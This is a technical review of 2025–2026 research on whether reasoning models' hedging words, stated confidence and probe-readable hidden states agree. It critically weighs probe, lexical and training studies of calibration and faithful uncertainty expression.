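In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) built 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and planted an error in each by changing the answer to an earlier step. The planted value might be one too high, ten times too large or in the wrong unit. Each problem also had a correct version with the same question, so a probe couldn't succeed by telling easy problems from hard ones. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode on and off.

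The probes detected the planted errors with AUROCs of at least 0.985 for every model. The best token-probability measure reached 0.574 to 0.694, depending on the model. Without thinking mode, the models wrote no hedges in 258 outputs each, and in thinking mode Qwen3-4B hedged 1 to 2 per cent of the time. When asked for a confidence score, the models gave scores almost only at the two ends of the scale, and answers at the two ends were wrong about equally often.

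Yet the same probes could not predict whether a planted error would make the final answer wrong (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). Goel and colleagues present this gap between detecting an error and predicting failure as their central result.

The wrong values were in the conversation the models had to continue, so a reader with a calculator could have found the errors. The probe may also have succeeded partly by detecting which numbers and words appeared. When the researchers averaged over all tokens, a probe on layer 0 already had an AUROC of about 0.91, and layer 0 represents each token before the model has related it to any other. The model does process the difference further, since at later layers the last token alone was enough for nearly perfect detection. The probes also detected kinds of error they had not seen in training, with AUROCs of at least 0.916.

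Goel and colleagues trained the probes to detect planted errors, so the probes' failure to predict wrong answers doesn't rule out that another probe on the same hidden states could predict them. The result is also imprecise because the sample is small. The accuracies for Qwen3-4B are consistent with 86 problems per condition, which would mean that in thinking mode it solved only 11 of the versions without errors. The planted error could then have spoiled at most 11 answers, and an AUROC based on so few cases is typically off by about 0.1.

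The study adds little about reasoning models in particular. Qwen3-4B's outputs in thinking mode averaged 89.5 tokens, far fewer than a normal reasoning trace. Its accuracy on the correct versions was 12.8 per cent in thinking mode and 29.1 per cent without it, so the model probably had too few tokens to finish.

Goel and colleagues also had the models redo the corrupted step whenever the probe detected an error. The share of traces in which the probe detected one then fell from 96–100 per cent to 32–39 per cent. For Qwen2.5-3B, redoing the step corrected 21 of 65 answers but made 16 others wrong. Removing the error evidently didn't remove the main cause of wrong answers. This is unsurprising, since the models solved only 23 to 31 per cent of the problems even when the earlier steps were correct.

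### A better calibrated forecast

Forecasting questions ask for a probability directly, so researchers can compare the probability a model states with one that a probe recovers. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, using Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained by reinforcement learning to predict real events. Questions usually came with several news articles, and the model reasoned before giving a short answer and the probability that it was right. The main test used ten forecasts for each of 302 questions.

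Their probe summarises how the hidden states vary together across the prompt and the trace, and predicts whether the forecast will be correct. Its calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probability. Forecasts with a stated probability of about 0.93 were correct 70 per cent of the time, and those at 0.75 were correct only 44 per cent of the time.

But the probe was no better than the stated probabilities at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758. A table that replaced 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44 would correct much of the overconfidence without hidden states. The comparison favored the probe because it was trained on thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, while the researchers did not adjust the stated probabilities. In a separate test on mathematics, they did adjust the stated confidence using known outcomes.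 The stated confidence then had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe, at 0.125 against 0.143, although the probe had the highest AUROC of the methods tested.

Two other models provide better evidence that hidden states can contain more information than the stated probability. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for the stated probability. The probe might have picked up probabilities mentioned partway through some traces, but its lead was 0.110 after the researchers removed those traces. For the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, a lead of 0.099 shrank to 0.055 after a similar check and was no longer statistically significant. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that probes have higher AUROCs than stated confidence, by 0.09 to 0.15 on recall and logic questions but only modestly on mathematics.

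Much of the signal the forecasting probe detects was present before the model began to reason. A probe given only the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.76, the same as one given the trace as well. Because all ten forecasts on a question share the same prompt, the prompt-only probe can distinguish between questions but not between forecasts on the same question. It could, for example, detect whether the articles contain the answer. The model was right 86 to 94 per cent of the time when they did, compared with 26 to 33 per cent when they didn't.

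Sarfati and colleagues made the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B answer without reasoning to see whether the forecasts themselves were settled early. On 67 per cent of the test questions, its answer matched the one it gave most often after reasoning. Its stated confidence hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two conditions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning in 4 per cent of cases and gave the same wrong answer in 72 per cent.

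These were open questions with answers such as names and places, so the result extends the evidence for early answers beyond multiple choice. Reasoning still led to a different answer on a third of the questions, so "largely settled" fairly describes the average question but not every forecast. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation, since the smaller model's forecasts often differed from one another even when it reasoned every time.

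Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the trace shows which evidence mattered. They removed one article at a time and found 460 cases in which the smaller model's stated probability moved by more than 0.05. In 107 of these, the trace changed no more than it would between two runs with the same prompt. A probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5 per cent of those 107 cases. Because of this result, they call their probes "lie detectors".

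That description is too strong. They measured changes in the trace by the overlap of words and characters, so replacing "likely" with "unlikely" would barely affect the result. When they added a misleading article instead, the model usually acknowledged its influence. It accepted and cited the article on 81.2 per cent of questions, and accepted it without mentioning it on 2.5 per cent.

### Encoded, used and reported

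A successful probe shows that a property, such as whether an answer is wrong, can be predicted from the model's hidden states. The probe learns which patterns go with errors from examples that researchers have labelled right or wrong. The model itself may never have learned that connection, so the probe's success does not show that the model knew about an error or hid it.

A probe may detect a different property from the one researchers intended. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe seemed to identify types of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy, but its accuracy fell to chance once the researchers removed features such as the number of answer options and the length of the response. Subhnil and colleagues show that the training target also matters. They compared wrong traces that one step had made practically unrecoverable with wrong traces that could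 still have ended correctly. A probe trained on correct and incorrect answers gave the unrecoverable trace the better score in 76 per cent of comparisons. A probe trained differently on the same hidden states did so in only 40 per cent.

To show that a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change that information and see whether the model behaves differently. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews experiments that removed grammatical properties from hidden states. Removing a property that probes detected accurately did not always hurt the model's performance much. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes that the removal must be complete and leave unrelated information intact. Yuan and colleagues subtracted a single direction and don't report whether a new probe could still find the errors. Neither their steering results nor the probe's accuracy therefore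 shows whether the model uses its error signal.

It is unclear how much of this information a model can report. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes could predict both accuracy and stated confidence from the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B, but that the two corresponded to almost unrelated directions in those states. The model could therefore represent how likely it was to be right without this affecting the confidence it stated. However, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) concludes that models retrieve their stated confidence from a representation that forms around the time they answer and contains more information than the token probabilities. This suggests that at least some internal information about confidence affects the confidence that models state.

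A probe trained on correctness is also a questionable standard for faithful calibration, because it may give a low score to a false claim that the model repeats in every sample. The model's confident wording would then look unfaithful, even though it matches the consistency of its answers.

Establishing that a model conceals errors would require even more evidence. Researchers would have to show that the model can report a particular error when circumstances favour reporting it, but omits the error when they don't. None of these studies tests for that.

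## What hedging words in a trace indicate

Anyone who can see a reasoning model's trace can count words such as "wait", "maybe" and "probably", while few users can run a probe on its hidden states. These counts predict wrong answers moderately well, sometimes better than repeated sampling. But the words don't necessarily reflect the model's internal confidence, because a model can write the same word for different reasons.

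### Doubt, checks and habit

A hedging word in a trace may reflect doubt. If a trace contains "maybe 36 pairs remain" and the model would reach another number in half of its repeated samples, "maybe" fits the model's internal confidence. A hesitation word may also start a check. A model might write "Wait, let me add that up again" after every long sum, however sure it is of the total. Or the word may be a habit from training, since a model trained on traces in which many paragraphs open with "Hmm" will tend to open its own that way.

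These functions overlap and are often hard to tell apart in the text. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) sorts the sentences of reasoning traces into categories. Its category for expressing uncertainty excludes sentences that outline concrete next steps, but the typical phrases it lists for that category include "I should double-check".

The judge in the Yale study has the same difficulty because it is given only the text. If "maybe 36" reflects low internal confidence in one trace and habitual phrasing in another, the judge has no basis for scoring the two differently. A routine check can sound just as hesitant. Low scores for such wording are correct as measures of decisiveness. But when researchers compare the scores with internal confidence, a routine check that sounds hesitant at a confident step counts as the model understating its confidence.

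Token probabilities don't reliably separate doubtful sentences from confident ones. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) lists the least probable sentences that a small distilled DeepSeek-R1 model wrote while solving logic puzzles. On one set of puzzles, they include "Hmm." (0.054) and "Or maybe not." (0.201), but also "That fits." (0.152). On a harder set, "Good." had a lower probability (0.033) than "Hmm." (0.121). The model could have continued in many ways at those points, whether the sentence it wrote was doubtful or confident.

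### Weighing hedges against checks

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, count hedges and checks separately and use their ratio to predict wrong answers. The vocabulary differs between models, so they build a dictionary for each one:

1. They ask four language models, five times each, for 50 words that show uncertainty and 50 that go with testing an answer. They keep the words that at least three of the models give in at least three of their five lists.
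2. They use embeddings, which represent the meaning of a word as a vector, to remove outliers and pick the ten most typical words for each purpose. The hedges include "possibly", "maybe" and "seems", and the checking words include "recheck", "verifying" and "prove".
3. They take 90 traces from the reasoning model, without using the correct answers, and collect every phrase of one to three words that occurs in at least nine of them.
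4. They compare each phrase g with the average vectors of the two word lists:

Δ(g) = cos(g, checks) − cos(g, hedges)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is higher for closer meanings. A phrase with a Δ above a set threshold counts as a check, one far enough below zero counts as a hedge, and the researchers ignore the rest. The models that supplied the words mixed up the two purposes by listing "hmm" as a word for testing an answer, and the filter had to remove it. Neither list of ten contains "wait".

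With h for the number of hedges in a trace and v for the number of checking phrases, the hedge-to-verify ratio is

HVR = h / (v + 1)

Six hedges and two checks give a ratio of 2, and six hedges and five checks give a ratio of 1. The idea is that a check resolves some of the doubt. The full SELFDOUBT score puts this ratio and the confidence percentage the model states after its answer on a common scale, then combines them.

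Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of questions, most of them multiple choice. The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers, averaged over the 21 combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | Samples per question | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SELFDOUBT (ratio and stated confidence) | 1 | 0.790 |
| Trace length and stated confidence | 1 | 0.775 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 1 | 0.751 |
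| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.745 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.741 |
| Trace length | 1 | 0.696 |
| Semantic volume | 10 | 0.651 |
| Geometric uncertainty | 10 | 0.636 |

The last two methods measure how widely the embeddings of ten sampled responses spread. SELFDOUBT beat semantic entropy, the best of the sampling methods, in 17 of the 21 combinations with about a tenth of the compute. Some of that lead comes from stated confidence, but the ratio alone beat semantic entropy in 13 of the 21. However, SELFDOUBT's lead over trace length and stated confidence together was not statistically significant (p = 0.152), so counting particular words may add little beyond trace length.

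The ratio also depends heavily on which phrases count. When the researchers varied the thresholds from 0.5 to 1.5 times their chosen values, its AUROC varied by up to 12.6 percentage points. They chose the word-list size that gave the highest AUROC on the same 21 combinations, which slightly favours their method. The paper gives no result for hedges alone, so it's unclear how much dividing by checks contributes.

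Of the 5,455 traces, 1,384 contained no hedges, and 96.1 per cent of those had correct answers. About 80 per cent of all the answers were correct, which implies about 75 per cent for the traces with hedges. The absence of hedges is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but hedging is only weak evidence that it's wrong.

One of the researchers re-examined the 54 wrong answers and attributed 46 of them to faulty answer keys, formatting or ambiguous questions, which would raise accuracy from 96.1 to 99.4 per cent. But 96.1 per cent is the safer figure, because re-examining only the answers marked wrong can't lower accuracy.

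The share of traces without hedging words depends mostly on the model. It was 53.3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.3 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 0.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only four of Gemini's seven unhedged traces were correct. The researchers could see only a summary of the reasoning for Claude, Gemini and Grok, so some traces may appear unhedged because the summary omitted the hedges.

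### Words that accompany wrong answers

A simpler approach is to check which words occur in traces with wrong answers. Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues did this in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) for DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on HLE and on Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 mathematics problems. Both models correctly answered about 9 per cent of the HLE questions and about 70 per cent of the Omni-MATH problems.

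They first calculated a hedging rate, the share of sentences in a trace that contain a word or phrase from a fixed list. Its correlation with correctness was −0.24 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.14 for Claude on Omni-MATH, and −0.10 and −0.04 respectively on HLE. The strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in correctness. The correlations may be weak partly because the list includes "should", "would" and "essentially" but not "maybe" or "wait".

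Individual words were better indicators of whether an answer was right. The researchers divided the accuracy of the traces containing a word by the average accuracy for that model and dataset. For DeepSeek-R1 on Omni-MATH, the result was 0.42 for "guess" and 0.51 for "stuck". Traces with "guess" were therefore right about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent overall. For Claude, "guess" was a much weaker sign of a wrong answer, at 0.80.

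Marking an answer wrong if its trace contains any of the five most harmful words gave a Matthews correlation coefficient (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect classification) of 0.305 on Omni-MATH and 0.215 on HLE. If half the answers were right and the rule misclassified right and wrong answers equally often, 0.305 would mean classifying about 65 per cent of answers correctly. A cut-off on the confidence the model stated at the end scored only 0.065 and 0.085, so the trace was much more informative on these datasets.

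But many of the predictive words don't express doubt. The 25 words most consistently associated with wrong answers include "positions", "combination", "constraints" and "four". These may reflect the type of problem. On Omni-MATH, DeepSeek-R1 solved 78 per cent of the algebra problems but only 58 per cent of those in discrete mathematics, where words like "combination" are common. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty words may also be more frequent on harder problems. The median hedging rate was about 10 per cent on Omni-MATH and about 20 per cent on the harder HLE.

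### What happens when researchers add or remove the words

In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) inserted and suppressed hedging words to try to find out what the words do in a trace, which correlations can't show. They had GPT-5 identify passages in which four reasoning models expressed uncertainty about mathematics problems, and counted how often certain words appeared there. The table separates words that soften a claim from words that interrupt or redirect the reasoning.

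| Effect on the text | Word | Share of passages |
|---|---|---|
| Softens a claim | maybe | 32.9% |
| Softens a claim | perhaps | 8.2% |
| Softens a claim | might | 6.6% |
| Softens a claim | seems | 3.3% |
| Interrupts or redirects | wait | 73.0% |
| Interrupts or redirects | actually | 12.4% |
| Interrupts or redirects | check | 10.5% |
| Interrupts or redirects | hmm | 8.3% |
| Interrupts or redirects | alternatively | 1.2% |

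The percentages add up to more than 100 because these words often occur together. They also don't show how often each word expresses uncertainty. "Wait" appears in most expressions of uncertainty but could still be used mostly for other purposes.

GPT-5 also looked for cases where a model questioned an earlier step although no error had been found. Averaged over the four models, the reasoning was wrong in only 24.4 per cent of these cases, ranging from 15.8 per cent for Qwen3-14B to 37.3 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The unfounded doubts could still be faithful if the model's internal confidence was low, which the researchers didn't measure. It's also unclear whether 24.4 per cent is better than chance, because that depends on how often the reasoning was wrong at steps the model didn't question.

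To test the effect of the words, Kim and colleagues took wrong solutions by two Qwen3 base models, cut them off partway and inserted a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?" The models continued to a correct answer in around 15 per cent of cases. Without the inserted sentence, the share of correct answers fell to almost zero when the cut came after 90 per cent of the solution. "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right" also led to corrections, even though it doesn't ask for a check.

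This result is the clearest evidence that hesitation words can trigger a check without expressing the model's own doubt, because the researchers chose the sentence and its position. They tested it only on wrong solutions. The same sentence might also make a model abandon a correct one, much as Yuan and colleagues found that having models revise every answer lowered accuracy by three points.

Kim and colleagues interpret the words as internal uncertainty put into text, where the model can act on it. They support this with a proof that occasional expressions of doubt are enough to bring a model's uncertainty down:

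E[τ] ≤ (E[H₀] − η) / (ρ · δ)

H₀ is the entropy of the model's initial prediction of the answer, η is a lower target entropy, and τ is the number of steps needed to reach η. At each step where the entropy is above η, the model expresses doubt with probability at least ρ, and each expression of doubt lowers the entropy by at least δ. If the entropy has to fall by 1.8 bits, with ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.06 bits, the model needs at most 300 steps on average.

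The proof is valid, but it assumes the disputed point, that each expression of doubt makes the answer less uncertain. A habitual "hmm" might not have that effect. Low entropy also means only that the model assigns most of its probability to one answer, which may be wrong.

Removing hedging words lowers accuracy. When researchers blocked nine of these words in two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, performance fell by around 10 per cent, and the models sometimes expressed doubt in other words. The researchers also fine-tuned models on 800 correct solutions that the models had written when instructed not to express doubt. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model's score on the 30-problem 2024 AIME fell from 80.0 to 43.3 per cent.

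A small amount of training can add hedging words to a model's traces. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 800 traces from other reasoning models, in which "wait" appeared an average of 77 times per response. The AIME scores of some Qwen models rose by up to 2.6 times, although 800 examples are too few to teach much mathematics. The researchers call expressing uncertainty a "linguistic habit". A learned habit would also be consistent with the drop in decisiveness after fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's traces. But other models got worse after training on the same 800 traces, so acquiring the habit does not by itself improve reasoning.

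### Fewer hedges when the model has the solution

A follow-up study, *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), added "likely" to the nine words and varied how much help R1-Distill-Qwen-7B received. The model answered 100 problems that it normally solves in one-eighth to half of its attempts. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

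| What the model received | Correct | Tokens | Hedging words | Words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A final solution without the reasoning behind it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written with the full solution at hand | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution, including the reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The researchers conclude that a model expresses less doubt as it receives more information. The first and last rows of the table support this, although most of the drop in the number of hedging words comes from shorter responses. The second row fits less well, because a correct solution raised accuracy from 30 to 78 per cent but the model used hedging words almost as densely as without it. Either the model remained unsure of a solution that its prompt described as correct, or its hedging depended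 little on how confident it was.

Self-distillation trains a model to imitate responses it wrote when it had extra information. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model separately on two sets of 800 correct responses, one written without extra information and the other with the full solution. Training on the first set lowered its AIME 2024 score slightly, from 54.8 to 51.0 per cent. Training on the second lowered that score to 20.2 per cent and its MATH-500 score from 92.2 to 65.5 per cent.

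The second set of responses was also about six times shorter, so the drop in accuracy could come from less reasoning in general. The researchers therefore ran a more direct test with reinforcement learning, which makes each token more or less likely according to its advantage, A. They replaced A with min(A, −0.5) for every hedging word, so that training discouraged these words even in correct solutions. Accuracy fell again, though less than under self-distillation. This is fairly good causal evidence that the words are useful, but the responses became shorter here too. The list of words also included "check" and "actually", and penalising those discourages checking even when the model has no doubt to express.

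In chemistry, by contrast, earlier experiments by another team found that self-distillation improved accuracy while making responses shorter, with fewer hedging words. The dataset had only six main types of question, and the test questions were of the same types. Kim and colleagues suggest that checks are redundant when problems are familiar and become more useful as problems vary. If so, the number of hedges a model needs depends on the task as well as on its confidence.

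The follow-up study also shows how much word choice depends on the model family. GPT-5 extracted about 99,000 expressions of doubt from eight models' traces for the same 600 problems and identified the word that signalled each one. "Maybe" was the most common signal for the Qwen3 models (37.9 per cent) and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models (23.5 per cent), while "perhaps" was the most common for OLMo (31.4 per cent). Because the problems were the same, these differences probably reflect training.

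### Confidence before and after a hesitation

If "wait" marks a loss of confidence, a model should be less confident just after writing it than just before. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, using Qwen3-VL, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model that answers questions about images, and a version of it trained to state better calibrated confidence.

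They searched the models' reasoning for markers such as "wait", "actually" and "I made a mistake", which occurred in 22.5 per cent of Qwen3-VL's traces and 57.2 per cent of the other model's. They cut each trace immediately before a marker and again at the end of the sentence, supplied the model's original answer both times, and had it rate its confidence from 0 to 10. Instead of taking a single rating, they calculated the expected value from the probabilities of the eleven possible scores:

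expected confidence = Σ (c/10) · P(c)

A model that gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 9 and 0.4 to a score of 8 has an expected confidence of 0.86.

Qwen3-VL's expected confidence changed by no more than 0.02 at 78.5 per cent of the markers. The calibrated model's expected confidence changed by more than that at 51.0 per cent of the markers, but neither model's confidence fell systematically. In one example, Qwen3-VL expressed hesitation six times, gave a wrong answer and rated its confidence at 9.

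This is good evidence that hesitations don't reliably lower the confidence these models state, but weaker evidence about whether hesitations indicate doubt. If a model writes "wait" because it is already unsure, its confidence should be low both before and after the word. A better test would compare confidence just before a hesitation with confidence at similar points without one. Markers such as "I made a mistake" can also introduce a correction, after which confidence should rise.

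Stated confidence may also be the wrong measure. When Yang and colleagues hid more and more of the reasoning from the models, stated confidence fell slightly, then rose again once they had hidden all of it. If stated confidence depends so little on the reasoning, a hesitation within the reasoning would hardly change it. But when Yoon and colleagues removed the expressions of doubt from the traces of the text-only reasoning model they tested, the model stated higher confidence.

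### Whether different hedges indicate different confidence

Particular hedging words also seem to be poor indicators of particular levels of confidence. Liu and Cohan found that the confidence behind a given hedge shifts between datasets, and that different hedges within a dataset have similar average confidence. The standard deviation of these averages was only 8 to 29 per cent of their mean, depending on the model, although internal confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1.

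The order of hedges was also unstable in models other than Qwen3-32B. Excluding unhedged sentences lowered the average rank correlation between datasets from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 0.79 to 0.47 for Qwen3-4B, but hardly changed it for Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, then, whether a sentence contains a hedge is more informative than which hedge it contains.

The internal confidence behind a given hedge also tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, with average correlations above 0.6 for seven of the 13 models. "Probably" therefore usually reflects more confidence on an easy dataset than on a hard one. These results are for final answers, where the prompt asked for at most one hedge per sentence when the model was uncertain. In a trace, a particular hedge is probably a less reliable sign of the model's level of confidence, because models also use hedges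 to begin a check or out of habit.

### Predicting errors without reporting confidence

Hedges can predict errors even if they have no connection with internal confidence. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 50 of 100 hard ones. It has learned to write "wait" during long calculations, so the word appears in 20 per cent of the easy traces and 80 per cent of the hard ones. Among questions of the same difficulty, it appears equally often in right and wrong solutions. The model is then right on 82 per cent of the questions where it doesn't write "wait" and 58 per cent of those where it does.

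Suppose also that the model gives the same answer every time it is asked a given question, so its internal confidence, measured by repeated answers, is 1.0 on all 200 questions. "Wait" is a useful warning to the reader, but wherever it makes the trace sound unsure, the trace expresses less confidence than the model has by this measure.

The published error predictions could arise in this way, because SELFDOUBT and *Lexical Hints* both compare traces for different questions. To rule this out, researchers would need many traces for each question, so that they could test whether hedges are more common in the wrong attempts and whether hedges cluster at the steps where resampled continuations disagree. The closest existing evidence for the second test is from the Yale study, which found a weak correlation between decisiveness and sampling consistency at single steps.

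## Prompts and training meant to bring wording into line with internal confidence

The easiest way to make a model's hedges match its internal confidence is to ask for this in the prompt, which works fairly well with ordinary language models. In the MetaFaith method, Liu and colleagues use GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write system prompts that draw on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Across ten datasets, their best type of prompt raised a model's average cMFG by up to 0.30 compared with a prompt that didn't ask for hedges, and by up to 0.24 compared with one that simply asked for them. People who compared the answers preferred MetaFaith's to those from the simple request 83 per cent of the time.

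That type of prompt tells the model that it is highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and supplies hedges to choose from. The version that Gani and colleagues used lists 17 hedges with a number for each, including "almost certain" (0.92), "probably" (0.69), "about even" (0.51) and "almost no chance" (0.07). Liu and colleagues also tested the two parts separately on PopQA, a set of factual questions. A range in the table means that the prompts written by GPT-4o and Claude had different average cMFG scores.

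| Model | Simple request | Hedges only | Self-description only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72–0.74 |

The hedges alone produced at least half of the gain in every model, although Liu and colleagues call the self-description crucial. None of the scores is above 0.75, which a model could reach by sounding half sure of every answer, so they don't show that the models' hedges followed their confidence. Some of the gain may come from models that had sounded certain of everything and now hedged everything moderately.

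### The same prompts on reasoning models

Gani and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B two such prompts. The first asks the model to express its confidence within its reasoning trace, based only on its own perception. The second adds the MetaFaith system prompt, with the 17 hedges, to the first. The table compares the second prompt with the ordinary one. The last two rows are averages over the five datasets.

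| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Decisiveness | cMFG\*, RCC | cMFG\*, DeepConf | cMFG\*, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, AIME | 0.628 → 0.772 | 0.834 → 0.852 | 0.788 → 0.780 | 0.788 → 0.797 | 0.661 → 0.662 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, LegalBench | 0.762 → 0.821 | 0.666 → 0.754 | 0.779 → 0.764 | 0.793 → 0.764 | 0.678 → 0.645 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, average | 0.499 → 0.554 | 0.717 → 0.744 | 0.771 → 0.766 | 0.784 → 0.783 | 0.660 → 0.654 |
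| QwQ-32B, average | 0.585 → 0.591 | 0.628 → 0.622 | 0.734 → 0.739 | 0.759 → 0.759 | 0.674 → 0.679 |

Accuracy rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, but faithfulness hardly changed. Averaged over both models, cMFG\* moved by less than 0.001 under all three estimators, and no single score rose by more than 0.015. The biggest gain in accuracy, on AIME, may not reflect better reasoning, because the prompt could also have raised accuracy by keeping more traces within the token limit.

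The scores stayed the same partly because the prompt barely changed the wording. QwQ-32B's decisiveness changed by no more than 0.017 on any dataset. The system prompt calls for hedges that reflect confidence "in the correctness of your answer", but the researchers scored the wording of the trace. The models may have hedged their final answers while wording their traces much as before.

On LegalBench, the prompt changed DeepSeek-R1-8B's wording, but faithfulness fell under every estimator. The model's average decisiveness had been slightly below its internal confidence by all three measures, and with the prompt it was above all three. Accuracy rose by six percentage points.

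Individual traces can still improve. With the combined prompt, DeepSeek-R1-8B's trace about the photographer's lens grew from 11 steps to 75, and its faithfulness rose from 0.500 to 0.800. The model correctly chose the safe and gave its confidence as "almost certain", a phrase from the list. But this compares one trace per prompt, and two traces for the same prompt can also differ widely.

### Rewarding accurate self-judgement

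Prompts leave a model's weights unchanged, so training might have a stronger effect. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, reward a model for stating its confidence faithfully, with a bonus if it can also tell how well it has done so. The lead author is the same as for MetaFaith. Each round of training works as follows:

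1. The model writes a group of responses to one question and attaches a confidence score to every sentence.
2. The researchers estimate the model's internal confidence in each sentence from repeated samples. They then calculate F, the share of sentences whose stated score is close enough to that estimate.
3. The model predicts F for its own response.
4. The accuracy of the prediction is Z = 1 − (F predicted − F actual)².
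5. If a response has a higher faithfulness reward than the group's average, the researchers multiply the difference by 1 + Z. They leave below-average responses as they are.

The resulting advantage, A, determines how much more or less likely training makes a response:

A = (o − ō) + (f − f̄) · (1 + Z) if f > f̄, and (o − ō) + (f − f̄) otherwise

Here f is the faithfulness reward, o is the sum of the rewards for correctness, factual calibration and format, and a bar marks the group's average.

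The self-judgement can change the order of two good responses. Suppose the first has a faithfulness reward 0.20 above average, but the model predicts that 30 per cent of its scores are faithful when 90 per cent are. Z is then 0.64, and the response gains 0.20 × 1.64 = 0.33. The second has a reward 0.18 above average, but the model's prediction is correct, so Z is 1 and the response gains 0.18 × 2 = 0.36, which ranks it above the first.

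The formula also gives faithfulness more weight overall. A prediction that is off by 0.5 still gets a multiplier of 1.75, so most above-average responses count for nearly twice as much as in standard reinforcement learning. Some of the method's advantage could come from this extra weight rather than from the self-judgement. Training with a constant multiplier of similar size would separate the two effects.

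Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and three sizes of Qwen3 on 2,000 PopQA questions, then tested them on ten datasets. To choose the training questions, they had the models rate how well their own hedges matched their confidence, and took the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest.

| Model and dataset | cMFG\*, standard reinforcement learning | cMFG\*, with metacognitive feedback |
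|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B, average | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B, HaluEval | 0.20 | 0.82 |

The reported gain of "up to 63%" is the relative increase in Qwen3-8B's average, from 0.51 to 0.83. The increase is large because standard training worked badly on datasets the model had not trained on, such as HaluEval, a test of hallucination detection. On PopQA itself the gain was 13%, and Llama's average rose by 9%. So the main benefit for Qwen3-8B was that faithful scoring carried over to other tasks.

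Liu and colleagues also plotted stated confidence against internal confidence on PopQA. After their training, the two were close at low confidence as well as high, which is better evidence of faithful scoring than a high cMFG\*.

These results are for numerical confidence scores. A second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, rewrites the response with hedges that fit each score. After rewriting, the average cMFG\* was 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.61 for GPT-5 and 0.70 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, both with a MetaFaith prompt. The rewriting makes the response more faithful, but the trained model does not choose the hedges itself, and the training does not target the wording of a long reasoning trace.

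### Distilling a probe into stated confidence

A probe can be much better calibrated than the confidence a model states, but someone who sees only text can't use one. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore use a probe to prepare training data and then discard the probe. They tested the method on two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B.

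Their probe reads the hidden state just before the final answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right. They had each model write 20 traces for each question drawn from TriviaQA and scored the traces with the probe. They then replaced the confidence stated after each answer, and any confidence numbers inside the trace, with the probe's score. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, rated whether the tone of the reasoning fitted the new number, and the researchers kept only traces with the top rating. They fine-tuned the base version of each model on 10,000 of these traces.

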